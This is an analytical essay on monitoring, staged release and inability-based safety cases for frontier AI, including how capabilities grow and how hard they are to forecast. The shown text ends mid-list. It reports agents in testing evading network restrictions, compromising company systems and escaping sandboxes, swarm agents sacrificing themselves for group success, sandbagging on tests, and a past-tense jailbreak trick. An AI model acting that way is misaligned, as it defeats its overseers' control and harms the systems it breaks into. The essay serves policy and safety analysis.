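# Monitoring and staged deployment of AI when future capabilities are uncertain

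## The problem: deciding on safeguards before the risks are known

Monitoring and staged deployment are two ways to limit the harm from an AI system whose abilities nobody fully knows yet. Monitoring means continuing to collect and review evidence about what a model can do, what it does in use and what harm results. Staged deployment means giving people access to a model in steps and deciding between steps whether to continue. AI companies and the governments that regulate them have to choose how much of each they want before they know what the next model will be able to do.

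The models at issue are *frontier models*, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They can draft a contract, write software or answer a chemistry question. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as one that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, whether or not anyone has shown that it does. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows whether the danger is there.

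### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for the answers they want, alternating this with tests until it meets their specification. Next they build a usable system around the model, with a chat window, perhaps a filter that blocks harmful requests, and often software that lets the model work as an *agent*, carrying out a job over many steps with tools such as a web browser. They then deploy the system, and afterwards monitor and update it. In practice the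 stages overlap, and developers return to earlier ones.

*Deployment* means putting a model to real use, so a company whose engineers write code with an unreleased model has already deployed it internally. Outsiders see very little of this internal use. Customers can be given different levels of access. They may get only a chat application, a connection that lets their own software send requests, or permission to train the model further for their own purposes.

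OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a recent example of a *staged release*. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first gave a preview only to "trusted partners". The US government had requested this limit to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July 2026.

A developer can also publish a model's weights. People can then run this *open-weights* model on their own computers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it gave up the ability to monitor how people used their copies or to take them back. Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but anyone determined can find a copy elsewhere.

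People can change course at every one of these points. What they can change shrinks as the model moves along.

| Point in the model's life | What people can still do | What is already hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Leave dangerous material out of the data, or decide not to train | Very little |
| Training and testing | Stop the run, retrain, add safeguards, shelve the model | The weights exist, and a thief could copy them |
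| Internal use | Cut the model off from company systems | Whatever it has already done on those systems |
| Limited access | End the trial or narrow it | What the trial users have learned or made |
| General release on the company's servers | Filter, update or switch off the model for everyone at once | Other people's dependence on it |
| Open weights | Publish a safer version and hope that users adopt it | Every copy that someone has downloaded |

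Early intervention can be more effective as well as easier. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent people from retraining a model for harm ten times as effectively as defences added after training. But the model may also lose some useful abilities, and a developer has to decide whether to remove the examples before there is a model to test.

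### Capability, tendency and oversight

A model's *capability* is what it can do when someone tries to get it to do it, and its *tendency* (Bengio and colleagues write "propensity") is how it usually behaves. A chat model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon is showing a tendency. If the same model answers when the user puts the question in the past tense, a trick that researchers have found to work, then it had the capability all along.

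An assurance that a model can't do something can fail when somebody tries harder, adds better tools or trains a stronger successor. If the assurance is only that the model won't do it, a different user or a different way of asking can be enough, with no change to the model. Bringing out what a model can do (the field calls this *elicitation*) takes skill and effort, so a poor test score may reflect a weak model or a weak attempt to elicit its abilities. In experiments, some models have even scored below their real ability.

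*Human oversight* is people's continuing ability to observe, correct, restrict or stop the development and use of an AI system. An engineer has oversight of a coding agent if she can read and understand the log of its actions and revoke its passwords. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control (whether anyone can monitor and stop the system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so).

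An episode that Rosenbacke and colleagues retell shows that a log does not provide oversight until someone understands what it records. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Publishing a model's weights cannot be reversed, and Rosenbacke and colleagues add that meaningful control over irreversible decisions exists only if somebody can intervene beforehand.

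### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this seldom happens. When a technology is young and easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

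More study alone does not resolve the dilemma, because the process that reveals a technology's effects also makes people depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and its consequences appear only as firms build it into products, sell it at scale and embed it in social and economic life. Dependence on AI is growing quickly. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Applications in health care, finance and education also rely on a small number of models, so repairing a fault in one model can disrupt work in all three sectors.

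*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two responses. Regulators can keep their rules flexible enough to follow the evidence, or researchers can try to predict early on which futures a technology might bring. Collingridge put much of his effort into making mistakes easy to find and fix. Genus and Stirling, who complain that people cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, list remedies he proposed, including keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error, and managing entrenchment before it becomes hard to reverse. He also thought that a society can change course more easily with many small units than with a few very large ones, which is nearly the opposite of how the frontier AI industry has grown.

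Staged release and monitoring fit this programme well. A limited release keeps dependence on the AI system low while people learn about its risks, and monitoring is meant to help them learn sooner.

AI does not fully fit Collingridge's picture of a technology that matures once. Frontier developers release a new model every few months, and each model has its own early period when its developer can still hold it back. That is an advantage over a technology such as a road network. However, the habits and business plans formed around earlier models carry over to the new one, while some of the evidence about those models goes out of date. Openly releasing a model's weights can also take it from fully controllable to impossible to recall in an afternoon, without any gradual entrenchment.

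*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* draws on the history of the internet to argue that early design choices and security protocols shape what later governance can do, and that the opportunity to set up an effective framework may not last. It also points out that some oversight exists even without rules written for a new technology. When Robert Morris released a self-spreading program that clogged the early internet in 1988, the courts applied existing law. Declining to choose safeguards for AI would likewise leave much of the choice to judges after harm has occurred.

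### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the policymakers' version of this problem the *evidence dilemma*. The best systems improve markedly from month to month, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and major legislation typically takes years. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks.

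In the short version of Collingridge's dilemma, early control is easy and the only difficulty is knowing whether to use it. The evidence dilemma also includes the consequences of getting early control wrong, since rules can become entrenched just as technologies do. Some current regulations, for instance, decide which models need closer attention by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, so the training threshold may be measuring the wrong thing.

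Evidence about risks arrives slowly, partly because some harms do not appear until people use the model. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Secrecy adds to the delay because developers do not have to disclose the problems they find in their own tests.

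The usual tools of risk management also fit frontier AI badly. A safety engineer normally begins with a product's intended use, but a frontier model has no fixed use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose ones existed, and that the science is not settled enough to supply replacements. An ordinary assessment then estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be, which nobody can do with confidence for many AI risks. Régis and colleagues reserve the word "uncertainty" for that situation, and they advise governments to spend less effort on predicting particular harms and more on reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of damage and staying able to adapt. This advice is sensible for governments, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether to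 release a finished model.

The dilemma is probably somewhat less severe than its name suggests, because policymakers can sometimes act and learn at the same time. Mandatory incident reporting and trials with a few hundred users, for example, are safeguards that also produce evidence. Several governments, including those of China, the European Union and the United States, have begun to introduce measures of this kind, though most are too new to evaluate. The dilemma is most severe for measures that produce no evidence while in force, such as a flat ban, and for irreversible steps.

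### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about AI safeguards often confuse three questions: whether today's system is dangerous, whether later systems will be, and what is worth doing before anyone knows the answer about later systems. Someone who thinks present models are harmless and doubts that their successors will be much worse may still favour incident reporting because it is cheap. A person who is very worried about later systems may also oppose a particular rule because it would do nothing to prevent the harm they fear.

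Tests of a current model are evidence of whether that model is dangerous, but only weak evidence about its successors. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities to permanently escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. Dealing successfully with a present danger is also weak evidence that people can deal with future ones. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, an independent scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the OpenAI episode and concluded that stopping it gave no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

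Choosing safeguards before the risks are known also depends on what each safeguard costs, how long it takes to build and whether it can be undone later, none of which depends on how dangerous a model is. If a monitoring system takes a year to build, a developer that waits for the first serious harm before starting will spend another year without it. Developers already reason this way. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although they had not shown that the models would do so.

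Even a correct assessment of present danger soon becomes outdated. "No immediate danger" was a fair description of GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI released in steps in 2019. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. By July 2026, the US government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of what they could do in cyberattacks. By December, Régis and colleagues could point to agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that had escaped their testing environments. Whether this amounts to immediate danger is debatable, but "no immediate danger" describes the strongest models of late 2026 far less accurately than it described GPT-2. An answer for one generation of models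 does not settle the question for the next, more capable one.

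## Why the limits of present systems do not show that later ones will be safe

The most common reason for thinking an AI system safe is that it cannot do serious harm. Developers have mostly relied on this *inability argument*, openly or tacitly, as Goemans, Buhl and colleagues noted in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The argument is good when it is limited to one system, tested in one way, for a limited period. But people often use it to reassure themselves about systems that nobody has built yet.

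### The inability argument, step by step

The careful version of this argument belongs in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until the system is retired.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how a developer could argue from inability. A *red team*, people who look for ways to misuse or defeat the system, starts from an outcome that everyone wants to prevent, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help. Testing that directly would be dangerous, so the team designs safe stand-ins called *proxy tasks*, for example a set of basic questions about weapon development. The argument then has six premises:

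1. The red team has identified the strategies by which users, or the system itself, could cause the outcome if nothing restricted the system.
2. A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers train it to do them, for instance on recorded examples of people succeeding.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
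5. The system will remain unable throughout the *deployment window*, the period for which the developer proposes to run it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and AI systems it is worried about.

If all six hold, the system can't cause the outcome in any realistic setting.

A developer can easily prove that a model has a dangerous ability by showing it succeed, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. If a model still fails after being trained on examples of a task, the examples may have been too few, or the model may be able to solve the task in a way that none of them shows. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet understand well when this kind of training works. They therefore want developers to demonstrate a *margin of safety* by testing easier versions of each task. A model that can't do a much easier version is probably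 far from being able to do the dangerous one.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of safety argument, which they compare to reasons for believing that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference, which in AI means taking the word of a credible AI adviser). An AI system may outgrow its inability, as an infant does. Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument highly for strength and practicality but consider its scalability weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the abilities that the red team tests for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly forecasts that early safety cases will rest on inability, while later ones will have to show that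 dangerous abilities won't lead to harm.

The formal argument expires when the deployment window ends, and extending the window means assessing the system again. Casual versions of the argument have no expiry date. When someone says AI can't do a certain thing, they usually mean that some model failed when somebody tried it.

### A successor can do more

A test result applies only to the model tested. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures what changes between model generations. The researchers work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same software, prompts and budgets, and added results from AISI's hacking tests. They counted a task as within a model's reach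 if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts.

Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analysed for this. In hacking, expert-level mathematics and command-line work, the gains were concentrated on the hardest tasks, which a model must fail for an inability argument to hold. Newer models also made better use of extra working time. On the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early as they were given more time, while later ones generally kept improving. A developer that tests every new model under the old limits may therefore miss more of each successive model's ability.

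### The same model gains ability after the test

A model can also become more capable after its main training is finished. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a finished model. People can give it tools, prompt it better, choose the best of many answers or train it a little further on good data. They can also put it inside a *scaffold*, a program that organises the model's work and lets it take actions.

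Each technique helps on different tests, so Davidson and colleagues used a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. If an enhanced model trained with computation C reaches a certain score, and a model without the enhancement would need computation C′ to reach it, the gain is C′/C.

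The estimates come from already published results in which small enhanced models beat larger plain ones, so they give a lower limit on the gain. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a copy trained to grade solutions picked the best. Together they did better than a model with 175 billion parameters that had ordinary further training but no grader. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold.

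| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times as much |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
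| Grading 100 candidate solutions | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

These numbers are rough, and some are probably too high. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique performs best. A large gain can also occur because extra training computation does little to improve results on that test. One extrapolation in the review gave a figure of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausible. They are more confident in the overall finding that cheap changes often match a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in training.

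The cost of improving a trained model matters as much as the size of the improvement. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so a technique costing 0.1% of that would cost $50,000. Few organisations can train a frontier model, but a great many can afford to improve one after its developer has finished testing it.

More recent measurements show that the gains from letting models work longer range from almost nothing to very large. McFadyen and colleagues let models use far more *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, than testers usually do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, a tenfold increase added 11.7 points, but the result varied widely between models and came from only 12 problems.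 Scores on a medical benchmark and a software benchmark each rose by about 0.3 points. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was nearly twice as large when the software told models whether each answer was right, which is the kind of feedback that someone trying to break into a computer gets automatically.

Scaffolds vary at least as much. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault and halves if they are counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder tasks Opus gained more from a structured scaffold than Anthropic's weaker models did. In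 a forum post comparing scaffolds across about eight benchmarks, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that switching scaffolds sometimes gave the same accuracy at a hundredth of the cost, and that the same switch could help one model and hurt another.

There is also good evidence that a tester's extra effort may improve a model's results only slightly. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests how well models act on their own, tried to improve GPT-4 as an agent. OpenAI's post-training had already raised the model's success rate by 26 points. METR's better tools, prompts and answer selection added 8 more, a gain that could be due to chance. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models did no better than METR's standard ones. However, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes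 two weeks of concentrated work on a hacking scaffold that raised a leading model's score by nearly 10 points.

Later gains are probably large when the original testers did a poor job and smaller when they did a good one. A developer can't be sure beforehand how well it has tested, and it can't test with techniques that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and adding a *safety buffer*, so that protections start below the level of ability that causes concern. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. Davidson and colleagues add that the buffer can be smaller if the developer keeps monitoring how people use the model and can step in.

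### Many copies can do what one copy can't

Testers usually report how often a single run of a model succeeds, but anyone who can pay for one run can generally pay for many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts.

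That formula overstates the danger in most real cases. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their failures tend to coincide. Failed attempts at a break-in may also alert the defenders. The formula applies best where failed attempts have no consequences and success is easy to recognise, as in programming. In one set of results that Davidson and colleagues analysed, a small model given a million attempts at each coding problem outperformed a model trained with about 100 times as much computation but given only a thousand attempts.

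Copies of a model can also divide up work. One of Starace's scaffolds had the same model act as planner, worker and reviewer. On the harder tasks, it beat the simple scaffold for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's, so dividing the work does not always help. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers examine each part of a deployed system by itself, then look separately for harm that the parts could cause by interacting. An argument that a single copy is incapable of causing harm addresses only the first of these steps.

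After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked other systems during testing in mid-2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. This is one executive's guess, but the agents he describes sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and testing one agent alone would not reveal that kind of behaviour.

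### Good behaviour may not carry over

A record of harmlessness shows little about a system's tendencies if the system could not have done the harm anyway. So when a system becomes too capable for an inability argument, it is not enough that millions of people have used earlier versions without anything terrible happening. Relying on that record means arguing from trustworthiness instead of inability, in the terms that Clymer and colleagues use, and that argument needs different evidence.

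A good record can mislead because conditions in use may differ from conditions in testing. For example, millions of users together may put far more effort into getting round a model's refusals than the testers did. Testing may also miss rare inputs that would cause a disaster. Another possibility applies only to quite advanced systems, which might behave well while waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. AISI found that models could deliberately underperform on tests when told to, but by late 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted.

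Safeguards against misuse don't automatically improve as models become more capable. AISI found almost no relationship between models' general ability and their resistance to users' attacks. Resistance depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into it.

### A claim that expired: attacks on company networks

In the spring of 2024, there was good evidence that no available AI model could carry out a long attack on a company's computer network by itself. In May, AISI reported that several models could complete simple security challenges meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with those meant for university students. An attack on a network requires dozens of steps in the right order, so models that struggled with single exercises were far from being able to carry one out.

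By November, Goemans and colleagues had drawn up a template for arguing this kind of point. One danger they considered was that a model might let a technically minded person with no security training work as well as an apprentice in the field. Their proxy tasks were *capture the flag* exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. That part of the argument was the first to weaken, because the best models went from completing fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 to completing half two years later.

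The broader claim remained true somewhat longer. AISI's December 2025 report still found that models struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. In one simulated network with nine flags, models increasingly captured the easiest of the first three flags but seldom the other two.

Four months later the claim was out of date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes testing it on a simulated corporate network the institute had built. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to take it over completely, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*,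 a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed an industrial-control simulation that the earlier version had failed.

Most of the change came from a stronger successor, but the testing conditions also mattered. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. At a success rate of three in ten, ten independent attempts would give about a 97% chance of at least one success.

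The simulation was easier than a real target because it had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. A narrower claim, that the model could not break into well-defended networks, may still have been true that April, but AISI's tests could not support it.

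Goemans and colleagues allowed for the possibility that claims of this kind could become outdated. Since nobody can test for attacks that nobody has thought of, their template requires evidence that the developer is monitoring for new attacks, has a written procedure for revising the safety case and can respond effectively. Developers cannot recall an open-weights model once they have released it, so its safety case needs more foresight from the beginning.

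### Three objections

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known objection in 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people may one day settle Mars and even overcrowd it, but nobody can do anything useful about the problem until they get there.

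Ng claimed both that the danger was remote and that work on it would be premature. The first claim was reasonable in 2015 but is much harder to defend after the tests of 2026. The second depends on whether the problem would develop slowly enough for people to respond. Settlers on Mars could watch their numbers rise for decades and act, whereas a new model may have an ability on its first day that its predecessor lacked. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested a better comparison: a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe when they arrive. Ng was right, though, that people can waste effort by working on details too early. Nobody in 2015 could have designed a useful filter for a chatbot's answers about viruses, because nobody knew what such a chatbot would be like.

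Amodei, who now wants to slow down, has a more specific objection. He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI development made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He writes that trying to solve their alignment problems (getting them to reliably do what people intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

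He is probably right about a pause whose only purpose was to study the models of 2023. Other preparations could begin with weak models or no models at all. AISI started testing in November 2023, when the best systems could barely manage beginners' hacking tasks. It then spent more than two years building harder tests, which is partly why it could recognise what Mythos Preview had achieved. Companies could also have used the time to protect their models from theft, and governments could have used it to write rules for reporting incidents.

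Amodei's comparison also undermines any comfort people take from those early models. If studying them could reveal so little about the alignment of later systems, their good behaviour is also weak evidence that later systems will be safe. And if researchers can learn the important lessons only from models that can already deceive and attack, they have to learn them before such models can cause a catastrophe. By Amodei's estimate for swarms of agents, they may have less than a year.

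Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise an objection that would hold even if capabilities kept rising quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that people control how much power a system gets. Before an invention can have large effects, it has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign them. In hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and ordinary caution slow adoption further. On this view, society will have time to notice problems and correct them.

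Much of this is persuasive. The OECD figures cited earlier, with a fifth of firms using AI in 2025, fit a gradual spread through the economy. But the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mainly affect people who must persuade a manager, train their staff and satisfy a regulator. A criminal who uses a model to attack badly defended networks doesn't have to do any of that. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, and that much of the protection lies outside the model, as when an email service blocks a fraudulent message. That may work if defenders improve quickly enough.

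Narayanan and Kapoor's view also replaces the inability argument with a version of the control argument, in which systems may become capable of serious harm but the institutions around them will prevent it. Those institutions then have to be maintained and checked to see that they still work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and they favour collecting evidence about AI's uses and failures and making society more resilient. Their objection is a strong argument against drastic limits on development, but it gives much less reason to stop monitoring what the systems can do.

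### The missing fire alarm and the time that safeguards need

All three objections leave room for people to act later, once the danger is clearer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether that moment would ever come in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When two of the experimenters' assistants sat in the room and ignored it, only one student in ten reported it.

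Yudkowsky explained that smoke can tell people about a fire, but an alarm also lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. He argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would give no such signal. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

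Events since then only partly support Yudkowsky. Tests for particular abilities have been somewhat better alarms than he expected any sign of general intelligence to be, and the US government's request that Anthropic restrict two models shows that officials can react to a specific danger. But Amodei, who says the 2026 swarm incident helped change his mind, also says it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. This is very close to Yudkowsky's prediction that people could see signs of danger and still disagree about whether to act.

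Even a clear warning can come too late. Let T be the time until a dangerous ability arrives and L the time needed to prepare a safeguard against it. If present systems are harmless, we know only that T is greater than zero, but waiting is safe only if T is greater than L. A plan to wait for a warning therefore works only if the warning comes at least L before the harm.

Four months after AISI reported that models struggled with multi-stage network attacks, a model completed AISI's 32-step simulation for the first time. That would have been enough time to install overdue security updates, but probably not to replace a hospital's old computer systems or pass a law. In arguing for early preparation, Yudkowsky borrowed a comparison from Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once.

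Taken alone, the lead-time argument would justify too many precautions, because somebody can always imagine a disaster that would take decades to prepare for. The argument is strong when the danger has a reasonable chance of arriving before the safeguard would be ready and the safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

### What remains when the argument lapses

When a premise of the inability argument fails, its conclusion loses support but may still be true. A new model may lack a dangerous ability that its developer has failed to rule out, and a model that has the ability may still be safe because of good controls or because it reliably behaves well. Without further evidence, a failure to show that a model is safe does not show that it is dangerous.

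Evidence that a model helps people make weapons would be a reason to keep it from the public. If a developer has no such evidence but cannot rule out that the model helps, it can reasonably test further, add a safeguard or begin with fewer users. The developers who released models with extra biological safeguards in 2025 could not rule it out.

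## How far future capabilities can be forecast

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability in its current model will also want to know how soon a later model is likely to have it. Researchers can forecast roughly how accurately a bigger model will predict text, and they have extrapolated, with moderate success, the length of the programming tasks that models can complete. They are much worse at forecasting when a model will first be able to do a particular thing, such as break into a well-defended network.

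### Scaling laws

In pre-training, a language model guesses the next token of a text over and over, and developers track its average error, the *loss*. A *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and then use to predict the loss of a much larger one. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ

Here C is the computation used in training, L₀ is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and a and b are constants estimated from the small runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation cuts the removable loss by about 11%. The improvement is slow but regular, so a company can roughly predict the loss before spending a large sum on a training run.

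*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, pointed out that a large model's specific capabilities were unpredictable even though its loss was predictable. Ganguli and colleagues thought that the predictable loss encouraged companies to build such models quickly, while the unpredictable capabilities made it hard to anticipate the effects of deploying them.

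A model's loss can fall predictably even if a specific ability improves suddenly, because the loss is an average over all the training text. Very little of that text involves multiplying three-digit numbers, so a model could go from very poor to excellent at multiplication with hardly any change in its loss. Scaling laws for pre-training loss also leave out whatever tools, scaffolds and further training add afterwards.

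### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests that find none in today's model give no warning that the next model will have them.

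Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps were a mirage that appeared only when researchers used scores that were discontinuous or far from proportional to the underlying improvement. For example, suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. An all-or-nothing score gives credit only when all ten digits are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰.

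| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises in fairly even steps, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, each of the first two models would most likely score zero. A tester who saw only those zeros would have no reason to expect the result in the last row, but one who counted correct digits could have anticipated it.

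Testers can therefore get earlier warning by scoring partial progress, as AISI did when it counted how many of the 32 steps in its simulated network attack each model completed. But many harms are all-or-nothing, so a smooth improvement in skill can still produce a sudden change in what someone can do with a model. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps has not taken over the network. If every step had to work the first time, a model that was 90% reliable at each step would succeed in about 3% of attacks, and one that was 99% reliable would succeed in about 73%. Real intruders can usually retry a failed step, which makes the success rate rise less steeply as reliability improves.

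*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that continuous scores smooth out some jumps in ability but not others. For instance, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs may then rise gradually even though no single model improves gradually.

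*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every jump in capability comes from how performance is scored. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because the problem is artificial and a model that writes out its reasoning can partly make up for missing layers by working in several passes.

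Schaeffer and colleagues' claim holds for many of the early examples, but not all of them. A harder problem for safety testing is that a smooth measure is easiest to find after the ability has appeared, when researchers know what to look for.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt at a smooth measure that works in advance is METR's *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. It expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in human working time. METR calculates it as follows:

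1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. The version it published in January 2026 had 228.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average.
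3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
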